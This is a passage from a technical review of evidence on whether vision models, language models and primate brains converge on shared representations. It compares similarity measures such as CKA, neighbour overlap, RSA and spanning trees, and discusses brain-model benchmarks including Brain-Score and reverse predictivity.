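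The experiments on images and captions cannot show whether the models' shared abstractions are natural or merely convergent, because all the language models learned from human writing and the vision models learned largely from photographs that people chose to take. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers also influence the models by tending to favour similar designs and aim for human-like performance. Models trained on data from very different sensors, with different architectures and objectives, would provide a stronger test. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models represent the same reality, much as Fodor and Lepore objected to Churchland.

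Similarity on ordinary inputs can also hide differences on other inputs. Image classifiers and people agree about most photographs of apples, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an experiment with classifiers trained on several resolutions of each image at once. Changing these classifiers' labels required edits that people could understand, such as adding a dark outline and snow to turn a cloud into a mountain. The more human-like concepts depended on this multi-resolution design, even though the images still came from the same world.

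A similarity score computed on 1,024 ordinary images and captions would not reveal such differences, because none of those inputs were optimised to exploit them. The score also averages over everything the models represent. Two models could group captions about animals, sports and buildings in the same way, and so share many neighbours, while representing honesty or harm quite differently. Researchers who want to rely on a particular concept would learn more by locating it in each model, changing it, and checking whether the models' behaviour changes in the same way, including on inputs chosen to make their outputs differ.

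## What level of structure models share

Neighbour overlap between vision and language models rises with model size more consistently than CKA does. The two measures can differ because two models can give an input the same nearest neighbours without agreeing on the other distances. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in its idealised form, predicts agreement on all distances, but the main evidence for it concerns only neighbours. Real models could agree on neighbours alone, on all distances, or on something in between.

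### Stronger and weaker kinds of agreement

Shi and colleagues rank similarity measures by how much two systems must share to match perfectly. One measure is stronger than another if a perfect match on the first guarantees a perfect match on the second. Identical distances between inputs guarantee that both systems order pairs of inputs the same way, from closest to farthest. The same order guarantees that every input has the same nearest neighbours, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

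| What two systems share, from strongest to weakest | Measure that is perfect in this case |
|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common factor | Linear CKA |
| All distances, up to a common factor and an added constant | RDM correlation (Pearson) |
| The order of all distances | RDM correlation (rank) |
| Each input's ranking of the other inputs | mKNN for every k |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | mKNN for one k |

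Suppose one system has a single unit, with activations of 0, 1, 3 and 7 for the inputs A, B, C and D. Another has three units, and its activations for the same inputs are almost equally far from each other.

| Pair | Distance with one unit | Distance with three units |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1.00 |
| B–C | 2 | 1.01 |
| A–C | 3 | 1.02 |
| C–D | 4 | 1.03 |
| B–D | 6 | 1.04 |
| A–D | 7 | 1.05 |

The order of the six distances is the same in both systems, so mKNN and the rank correlation are both 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, but linear CKA is only 0.62, and shuffling the inputs would still give 0.58 on average. CKA is low because it depends on the ratios between distances. A is seven times as far from D as from B in the one-unit system, but only 5% farther in the other.

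The gap can be much larger with more inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that if one system's distances become more and more equal while keeping their order, CKA approaches √(PR / (*n* − 1)), where PR is the other system's effective dimension and *n* is the number of inputs. If the other system places 1,024 inputs along a single line, this limit is 0.03.

The guarantees hold only for perfect agreement. Unrelated wide layers can have a high CKA but almost no neighbour overlap, so a pair of models can score high on a stronger measure and low on a weaker one. Shi and colleagues therefore order complete tests, each of which includes the tolerance, the number of inputs and neighbours, the choice of layers and any calibration. They call this order a lattice because an analyst can combine any two tests into a stronger test that requires a pair of models to pass both, or a weaker test that requires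 the pair to pass at least one.

### Neighbour overlap in larger datasets

Huh and colleagues compared each input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images and captions, or roughly the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues used the same inputs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-identical images and repeated captions. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, mKNN between the vision model DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

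A larger collection contains closer matches to the query, and the two models may pick different ones. In one of Koepke and colleagues' examples, the vision model finds a car in the same pose as the query, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. A small collection may contain neither match, in which case both models pick some other car and appear to agree.

The score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, whereas 0.135 was about 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues do not count this higher ratio as evidence of convergence, because identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size.

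Larger collections don't force the overlap between models down to zero. With k = 1 and up to a million items, the overlap between models of the same kind stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. Choosing the best layers again for each collection size did not prevent the overlap between vision and language models from falling. Neither did replacing the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, although this raised the scores.

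The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the collection so that the comparison always covered the nearest 1% of items. Similarly, with a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original trend reflects coarse categories rather than a representation shared in detail. They make the same point about Gröger and colleagues' finding that models converge on local neighbourhoods, since ten neighbours among about a thousand inputs are not very local.

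Shi and colleagues reply that using a fixed number of neighbours, k, means comparing models at a finer scale as the dataset grows. Ten neighbours are the nearest 4% of 256 images but the nearest 0.06% of 16,384, so the overlap at a given scale may not have changed. They measured overlap on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, using the models' middle layers. With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. How fast it fell depended on which models they compared. The slopes below come from plotting the logarithm of the overlap against the logarithm of the number of images.

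| Models compared | Median slope | Overlap lost when the dataset doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Pythia-410M with different random seeds | −0.01 | Less than 1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 33% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −1.00 | 50% |

When k = 10 and k = 100 covered the same share of the dataset, their median overlaps differed by at most 4%. The fall in overlap at k = 10 therefore does not show that the coarse agreement was an accident of a small dataset. But Koepke and colleagues had also described their test as one of increasingly fine scale. The flat slope for the Pythia copies supports their main conclusion because it shows that two models can keep the same neighbours at finer scales, which these vision and language models do not.

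Shi and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for the different slopes. If both models represent nearby inputs smoothly, the overlap should level off above zero as the dataset grows. It should approach 1 if, around each input, the two representations differ only by a uniform change of scale, and fall to zero if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. This explanation remains a conjecture. A predictor based on their theory, which they had been unable to validate, gave a slope of −0.24 for vision and language models instead of −0.57.

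The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the layer. With 1,024 images and k = 10, using the vision models' last layers raised their median overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144. The slope was still −0.42, so overlap still fell at finer scales.

### Where vision and language models disagree

Koepke and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement using ImageNet photographs, which have class labels, paired with generated captions of different lengths. Similarity between vision and language models rose as the captions became more detailed, but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words. It reached 83% to 92% of the similarity between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA with rank correlation.

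CKA gives more weight to the directions along which responses vary most, and these were the directions on which the models agreed. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA score was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55 but lowered CKA by only 0.01. Different vision models agreed with each other on the weaker directions, as did different language models, so those directions were not just noise.

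Most of this decline came from differences within classes. Averaging the responses to all the photographs in each class reduced the decline from 0.10–0.25 to 0.05–0.08 across twelve language models. This supports the view that the models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

The scores within and between classes support it less clearly. Within a class, the RSA score between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the score between two vision models. Between classes, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to two vision models, then, vision and language models agree about as well within classes as between classes.

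### Recent language models

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They fitted a line to the 19 language models in the original study, predicting overlap with DINOv2 from benchmark performance, and applied it to 36 newer models. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative R² means the line predicts worse than the newer models' average overlap would.

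| Benchmark | R² for newer models |
|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | −1.75 |

The trend therefore held partly for the benchmarks closest to predicting text and failed for the others. With calibrated RSA and CKA, R² was negative for all six benchmarks. Further training, such as teaching models to follow instructions, does not explain the failure, because newer models without it also fell below the trend line on the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

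A negative R² shows that the old line fits poorly, but similarity could still rise with some kinds of ability. A model may get much better at arithmetic without learning anything new about what photographs show. Koepke and colleagues also used the same four DINOv2 vision models throughout, which could limit the similarity. The newest language models they tested were open-weight ones from 2025, such as Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so the test doesn't cover later systems.

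### Several captions for one image

The original test pairs each image with one caption. To see how much the result depends on this pairing, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions per photograph and another with 12 generated images per caption. As they added captions for each photograph, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. As they added images for each caption, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

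This drop is weak evidence about the models, because it follows almost directly from how mKNN counts neighbours. With 12 images for one caption, an image's ten nearest neighbours may all be other images for that caption. The language model gives all 12 the same vector, so the analyst has to treat them as one item. The caption's neighbours are therefore captions for images outside this group, and the two lists cannot match.

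CKA and RSA, computed from the same responses, barely changed. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 as the number of captions increased, and between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images increased. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the fall in mKNN as a limitation of that measure. Their proposed version, which counts all the items within a fixed distance of each query and groups items from the same source, stayed stable.

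### Comparing spanning trees

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the contrast Gröger and colleagues drew between mKNN and measures such as CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and also ignores the values of the distances. They wanted a measure that covers the whole dataset but, like mKNN, only compares which inputs go together.

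They chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, the analyst goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and links each pair unless earlier links already connect it. In the one-unit example, the analyst links A with B and then B with C, skips A and C because they are already connected through B, and links C with D. A tree for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two systems' trees have in common.

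Two systems can rank every input's neighbours identically and still have different trees. Shi and colleagues prove this with four inputs near the corners of a rectangle two units wide and one unit high. The first system has a top side of 2 and a bottom side of 2.1, and the second has a top side of 2 and a bottom side of 1.9. Every input ranks the other three in the same order in both systems. Both trees contain the two short sides, but the first tree connects them along the top and the second along the bottom. If two systems put all the distances in the same order, their neighbour rankings and trees are both guaranteed to match.

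You et al. compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the original 1,024 images and captions. After calibration, all 204 pairs shared significantly more neighbours and tree links than expected by chance. Both scores generally rose with model size, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the pairs.

They then required the shared links to have similar lengths. They divided each model's distances by its own 90th-percentile distance and gave each shared link a weight of

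e^(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. They weighted shared neighbours in the same way. The next table gives the average share of the unweighted score that remained.

| Tolerance τ | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
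|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance lowers the score for any two models that aren't identical, as You and colleagues acknowledge. They put more weight on the trend, which became flatter for both neighbours and trees as the tolerance tightened. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models, and with distances that account for how the data varies around each input. They conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales, and much less on distances.

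Part of the flattening may come from noise. When τ is very small, only the few links whose lengths happen to match closely affect the score, so the score will follow model size less reliably.

### How much of a tree is local

The evidence for global agreement depends on the tree containing more than links between nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues show that every tree must include the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The procedure always adds this link because the input is still unconnected when the analyst reaches it. In the one-unit example, all three links are nearest-neighbour links.

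In 136 pairs of vision and language models, compared on 2,047 images and captions, about 88% of the shared tree links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 85% of each language model's tree, so even a random selection of its links would have given nearly the same figure. The overlap between trees was typically only 1.2 to 1.3 times the overlap between nearest neighbours. The close correlation that You and colleagues found between mKNN and tree overlap is therefore expected, since both measure mostly local structure.

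The remaining links connect groups of neighbours and are better evidence of global agreement. Models shared more of these links than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layers. But the average pair shared only about 5 at the middle layers and 11 at the last. Shi and colleagues could not establish whether the number rises with model size. For the last layers of the BLOOMZ family, the trend was 0.57, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The models therefore share some global relations, but the evidence that they converge on them is weak.

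### Whether the models agree on the order of distances

Two models that agree on relations but not on distances may put all distances in the same order and differ only in their values, as in the example with one and three units. Shi and colleagues had proved that two contrastive objectives can produce this difference. If pretrained vision and language models also differed only in this way, an increasing function would convert one model's distances into the other's.

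Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting increasingly flexible curves to the squared distances of the same 136 pairs of models, on 1,024 inputs. Multiplying by one constant and adding another removed about 87% of the discrepancy at the middle layers and 83% at the last layers. Allowing any increasing curve removed at most about another 0.1%. Allowing a separate increasing curve for each input removed about another 3%, leaving 10% to 12%.

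The models therefore differ in which inputs they represent as closer together, as well as in how much closer. Comparing only the order of distances would not remove this difference. This is consistent with the low rank-based RSA scores that Koepke and colleagues found on ImageNet.

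## What comparisons with brains can support

Artificial networks may resemble each other partly because people choose their designs and training data. Brains have a different history, so a network's resemblance to a brain looks like better evidence that its representation reflects the world than its resemblance to another network. Huh and colleagues cite this resemblance to brains as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggest that brains and networks face the same problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds. However, nobody can record all of a brain's activity, so every similarity score depends on which part the experimenter measured.

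### What a recording captures

An analyst can read every unit in a network layer, but electrodes in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex typically cover only a few hundred sites in a region with millions of neurons, so similarity scores may need a correction for this limited sampling. fMRI covers the whole human brain, but each voxel averages many cells. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen et al., 2023) reports that one whole-brain fMRI scan usually takes one to four seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) and MEG track activity much faster but locate it poorly.

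How well a model predicts brain responses depends considerably on when those responses are measured. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that the top layers of convolutional networks predicted about 50% of the variance in the earliest IT responses to images, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. For many of the harder images, the information needed to identify the object emerged only in that later period. Kar and colleagues infer that feedback connections, which these networks lack, matter for recognition. An fMRI scan would blend the early and late responses.

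How well a network predicts brain responses also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* reports that networks predicted IT responses less well when monkeys were performing a task than when they were only looking at the images. The drop was largest for late responses. The paper had predicted the opposite, since the networks had learned to recognise objects.

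### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same image. No model of the image can predict that variation, so even a perfect model scores below 1. The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model would get.

Suppose a neuron's true average responses to a set of images have a variance of 4, and its individual responses scatter around those averages with a variance of 12. If the experimenter shows each image once, only a quarter of the measured variance comes from the images. A model that predicts every average exactly would correlate at 0.5 with the measurements. Averaging 12 presentations reduces the noise variance to 1, and the same model's correlation rises to 0.89. A weaker model whose predictions correlate at 0.7 with the true averages would score 0.35 with single presentations and 0.63 with averaging. Dividing each score by its ceiling, the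 exact model's correlation with the same measurements, gives 0.7 both times.

Researchers don't know the true averages, so they estimate the ceiling from how well repeated measurements agree. For example, *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) fitted a network to neurons in primary visual cortex and tested it on 355 of them. The network's average correlation was 0.56, which is 66% of the ceiling of 0.851. Squaring both numbers to compare variances gives 43%. Percentages of a ceiling are therefore hard to compare between papers unless both use correlation or both use variance.

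Nili and colleagues' toolbox estimates a ceiling for RSA scores from the differences between subjects. The analyst correlates each subject's RDM with the average RDM of the other subjects to get a lower limit, and with the average RDM of all subjects to get an upper limit. A model whose score falls between these limits matches a typical subject about as well as the other subjects do. With few subjects or noisy recordings, a poor model can reach that range.

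Neither kind of ceiling corrects for confounds in the images, so a network that responds only to shininess can reach the ceiling of a brain area that responds only to shape.

### Humans and monkeys

The first major use of RSA compared human and monkey responses to 92 photographs of isolated objects. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, scanned four people with fMRI and used recordings from 674 neurons in the IT cortex of two monkeys. They computed an RDM for each species and correlated the two sets of 4,186 distances.

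The correlation between the two species' RDMs was 0.49. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate ones. Similarities between objects within a category also matched to some extent, so the division between categories doesn't explain all of the correlation. An error specific to fMRI or to electrodes would be unlikely to produce the same arrangement in both RDMs. The match is therefore decent evidence of a shared geometry for these photographs, although it doesn't identify the visual features behind it.

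Monkeys and humans may also categorise images differently despite a shared geometry. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses monkeys that learned rules for sorting images and then applied them to new ones. The monkeys generalised the distinction between animate and inanimate objects but failed with categories defined by human culture. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Researchers may therefore prefer different networks depending on whether they use monkeys or humans as the standard.

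### Ranking networks by their resemblance to brains

Researchers soon began using brain recordings to decide which network was the best model of vision. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, combines several such tests. In the version described in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the analyst fits a regression from a network's activations to each recording site in IT and V4, an earlier visual area. The score for an area is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, usually from the layer that predicts best. The overall score is the average of the two area scores, a score for matching human choices, and a score for predicting when IT resolves an object's category.

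Researchers also use RSA to rank networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine network designs with human IT on 62 images. Training the networks to recognise objects increased the share of explainable variance they accounted for by 57%. Reweighting their features and layers to fit the brain data improved the match by a further 124%, measured on new images and subjects. After training and fitting, all nine designs matched IT about equally well. The networks apparently had suitable features but weighted them differently from the brain, and an unfitted RSA score depends on those weights. Fitting removes that dependence, but it also removes most of the differences between networks that a ranking is supposed to detect.

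Regression and RSA can therefore rank the same networks differently, as the four-photograph example shows. One network is the stretched version, with the second unit's activations four times larger. The other has only the first unit, which separates animals from vehicles.

| Network | Regression, network predicting brain area | Linear CKA with brain area |
|---|---|---|
| Second unit multiplied by four | 0.96 | 0.37 |
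| First unit only | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The stretched network is the better model when judged by regression, because it contains some extra information about the brain area and the fitted weights can undo the stretch. CKA gives a much higher score to the one-unit network, which can't distinguish a dog from a cat.

This problem arises in practice. In *Conclusions drawn from neural network to brain alignment*, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) compared networks with brain recordings and found that the choice of measure, such as linear regression or RSA, changed both the ranking of the networks and which layer best matched each brain area. Cloos and colleagues found similar disagreements between measures when they compared recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, with two sets of monkey recordings. The measures disagreed even on whether the networks or altered copies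 of the recordings were closer to the original recordings.

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) analysed 80 models scored on 69 measures of similarity to human or animal vision, covering both neural activity and behaviour. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Brain-Score's simple average also gave behaviour a much larger influence on the overall ranking than neural activity. Some disagreement between measures is reasonable, since a model can imitate people's choices without imitating their neurons. But the disagreement means that "the most brain-like network" has no clear meaning until the researcher names a measure and a brain area.

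### Predicting the model from the brain

Brain-Score measures how well a network predicts neurons' responses. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also measures how well neurons predict the network, by fitting regressions from recordings in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex to each network unit. According to *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that March, the experiment used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

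The best networks explained about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but many of the networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. The neurons of two monkeys predicted each other about equally well. Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the rest "unique". An earlier abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reports that the best-predicted units were also better at predicting which objects people and macaques would confuse.

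A symmetric score can't reveal this kind of mismatch. Suppose each unit and each neuron follows one image feature, all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is no noise. The three cases below then have the same linear CKA.

| Features | Network explains neurons | Neurons explain network units | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain has 2, network has the same 2 and 8 others | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
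| Network has 2, brain has the same 2 and 8 others | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Each has 20, of which they share 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A network may contain everything a brain area represents and much else besides, or it may be missing most of what the area represents. A researcher trying to improve the network would need to know which is true, and CKA can't distinguish the two cases. Forward prediction alone, which predicts the brain area's responses from the network's, would give the first network a perfect score despite its extra content.

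Weak extra features can also have almost no effect on CKA. If the network's eight extra features vary only a tenth as much as the two shared ones, CKA rises above 0.999. The neurons still explain only 20% of a unit's variation on average, because this average counts every unit equally, however little it varies.

The comparison between monkeys controls for the possibility that the neurons predict network units poorly just because the experimenter recorded too few of them. If network units resembled IT neurons, a sample of neurons that predicts another monkey's neurons well should also predict the network's units well. The asymmetry is therefore good evidence that the typical network unit differs from the typical IT neuron. It is weaker evidence that the extra dimensions are "biologically inaccessible", as Muzellec and Kar describe them. Unrecorded neurons could contain the information in those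 dimensions, or it could be present too weakly for the regression to find.

Reverse predictivity also depends on the network's coordinates. In the example with eight weak features, a rotation can mix all ten features so that each unit carries an equal share of the two strong ones. The neurons then explain 96% of the average unit instead of 20%. The rotation changes neither the information in the network nor its CKA with the brain area. Nonlinear steps limit such rotations in real networks, but the percentage still depends on both the individual units and the information they hold together.

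In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) show that training without brain data can change the asymmetry. They trained a ResNet-50 to match different views of the same photograph, and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance in one layer fell from its strongest direction to its weaker ones. They compared that layer with 168 IT recording sites on 3,200 images, keeping only reliable sites and correcting each prediction for noise.

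Concentrating the variance in fewer directions raised reverse predictivity from 12% to 29%. Kostousov and colleagues combine forward predictivity (F) and reverse predictivity (R) using their harmonic mean, 2FR/(F + R), which rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but these figures imply a fall from roughly 60% to about 33%. Prediction became more symmetric partly because the network got worse at predicting neurons. Symmetry is therefore not enough to show that a network and a brain area are alike, since two systems that share very little can predict each other equally badly.

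### Dimensions that many networks share

If networks contain many features that IT lacks, one way to find the features they share with IT is to look for those that recur across networks. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

For each model, Mahner and colleagues computed an RBF similarity for every pair of photographs, using activations from the layer before the output. They then approximated the resulting table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a weight of zero or more on every dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. To score how widely a dimension is shared, they matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, averaged the agreement over all the other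 models, and corrected for the agreement expected after shuffling the photographs. A score of 1 would mean that every model had the same dimension. The highest score was 0.54, and most models had both widely shared and highly model-specific dimensions.

People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. The shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by meaning, such as animals or food. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its size (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge as they become larger and more capable.

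Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted brains and behaviour better. Across the 162 models, how widely a model's dimensions were shared correlated at 0.74 with how well it predicted macaque IT, and at 0.76 with how well it predicted which of three photographs people would choose as the odd one out. These correlations could partly reflect a few groups of unusual models. For example, 25 networks had each learned a single visual task, such as removing noise, and their dimensions were much less widely shared than those of most models.

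A comparison within each model avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues split every model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted IT significantly better, and it predicted 42% of the human choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference between the halves is small, but the more shared half improved on guessing by more than twice as much as the other half. They also found that the dimensions became more widely shared in eight of nine models given further training to match human similarity judgments.

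These results support the idea that networks and primates share some structure that doesn't depend on a particular network's design. They don't show that every possible visual system would share it. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models are ones people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. Both choices favour dimensions that matter to people.

The shared dimensions also make up only part of each model's representation. Removing a widely shared dimension degraded a model's similarity table about as much as removing a model-specific one. A network can therefore contain the dimensions that best predict IT and still have a largely idiosyncratic geometry, as reverse predictivity suggests.

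### The dispute over predictive brain models

Mineault (2026) reviews the evidence in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* and concludes that vision models and brains are not on course to converge. Networks explain only about half of the variance in high-level visual neurons, and Mineault says this figure has hardly moved in ten years. Linsley, Feng and Serre found in 2025 that among image networks above roughly 70% accuracy on a standard test, the more accurate ones predicted high-level visual neurons less well. Gokce and Schrimpf found that more training data kept improving the match with human behaviour, while the match with neurons levelled off.

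Mineault also suggests how this fits with earlier evidence that networks and brains share a small set of universal dimensions. The methods behind that evidence mostly detect high-variance directions, so they may miss many specific features that each vary only a little. The example with a CKA above 0.999 is an extreme case. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the specific dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found were not weak.

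If networks did converge on the brain's representation, neuroscientists could in principle wait for better networks and study those instead. Mineault rejects that approach and argues that "divergence between capable neural networks and brains becomes a central object of study". Mineault made this argument in a debate with the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), the two disagreed about whether models that predict brain activity will also explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

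The debate matters in practice because Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others are building large models trained directly on brain recordings. Such a model learns from the data it is supposed to resemble, so a close match with a brain is not evidence of convergence. The model can still help predict the results of experiments. Whether it also explains those results depends on what researchers can learn from its internal workings, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

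Comparing brains with each other is a good answer to the complaint that similarity scores are arbitrary, because it gives the scores a reference point. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should match a brain as closely as brains match each other. A model that scores 0.6 would therefore succeed if two monkeys' brains also score 0.6 against each other, and fail if they score 0.9. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) applies a similar idea to the mapping between model and brain. Researchers identify the kind of mapping needed to predict one animal's neural responses from another's, and allow the model only that kind.

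Comparisons with brains help with the problem of reparametrization freedom, because measurements from several animals can show whether activity in one healthy brain is a stretched version of activity in another. If it is, a measure that gives a network a lower score for such stretching is too strict. Comparisons among artificial networks alone provide no equivalent standard, because researchers choose which networks to include.

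The standard still varies with the measure, the recording and the inputs. Two monkeys' responses may match closely for photographs of isolated objects and less closely for films, or match early but not late, so a network could meet the standard in one case and not in another. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that researchers usually test predictions on images of the same kind as those used for fitting. Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, used moving objects and found that networks trained to predict what happens next came closest to macaque IT. IT's responses mostly reflected an object's appearance at first and later reflected its motion regardless of appearance, a change that none of the networks reproduced.

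Systems that work very differently from the brain can also predict its responses well. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared vision models and language models as predictors of visual cortex in four people and six macaques, using 1,000 captioned photographs. The patterns of prediction were markedly similar in the two species. Macaques don't understand captions, so the language models' success can't depend on the brain using language. Conwell et al. attribute it to regularities in the visual world that also appear in text. This partly fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since text and images lead to related structure. It also means that predicting visual cortex is poor evidence that a model sees the way a brain does.

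A failure to predict brain responses is often more informative than a success, because a success has many possible explanations. If a flexible regression can't predict a reliably measured response from a model, the model probably lacks something that affects that response, or holds it in a form that the regression can't extract. The poor predictions of late IT responses are an example.

Experiments that change the images can rule some of these out. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) explains that two models can predict neurons equally well on ordinary images but respond very differently when those images are slightly altered. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a direct test in monkeys. Researchers took several leading models that appeared to predict neural activity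 equally well and used each one to create sequences of images intended to move a neuron's firing precisely up or down. They then showed the images to monkeys while recording from the neurons, and found that the models differed in how well they could control them.
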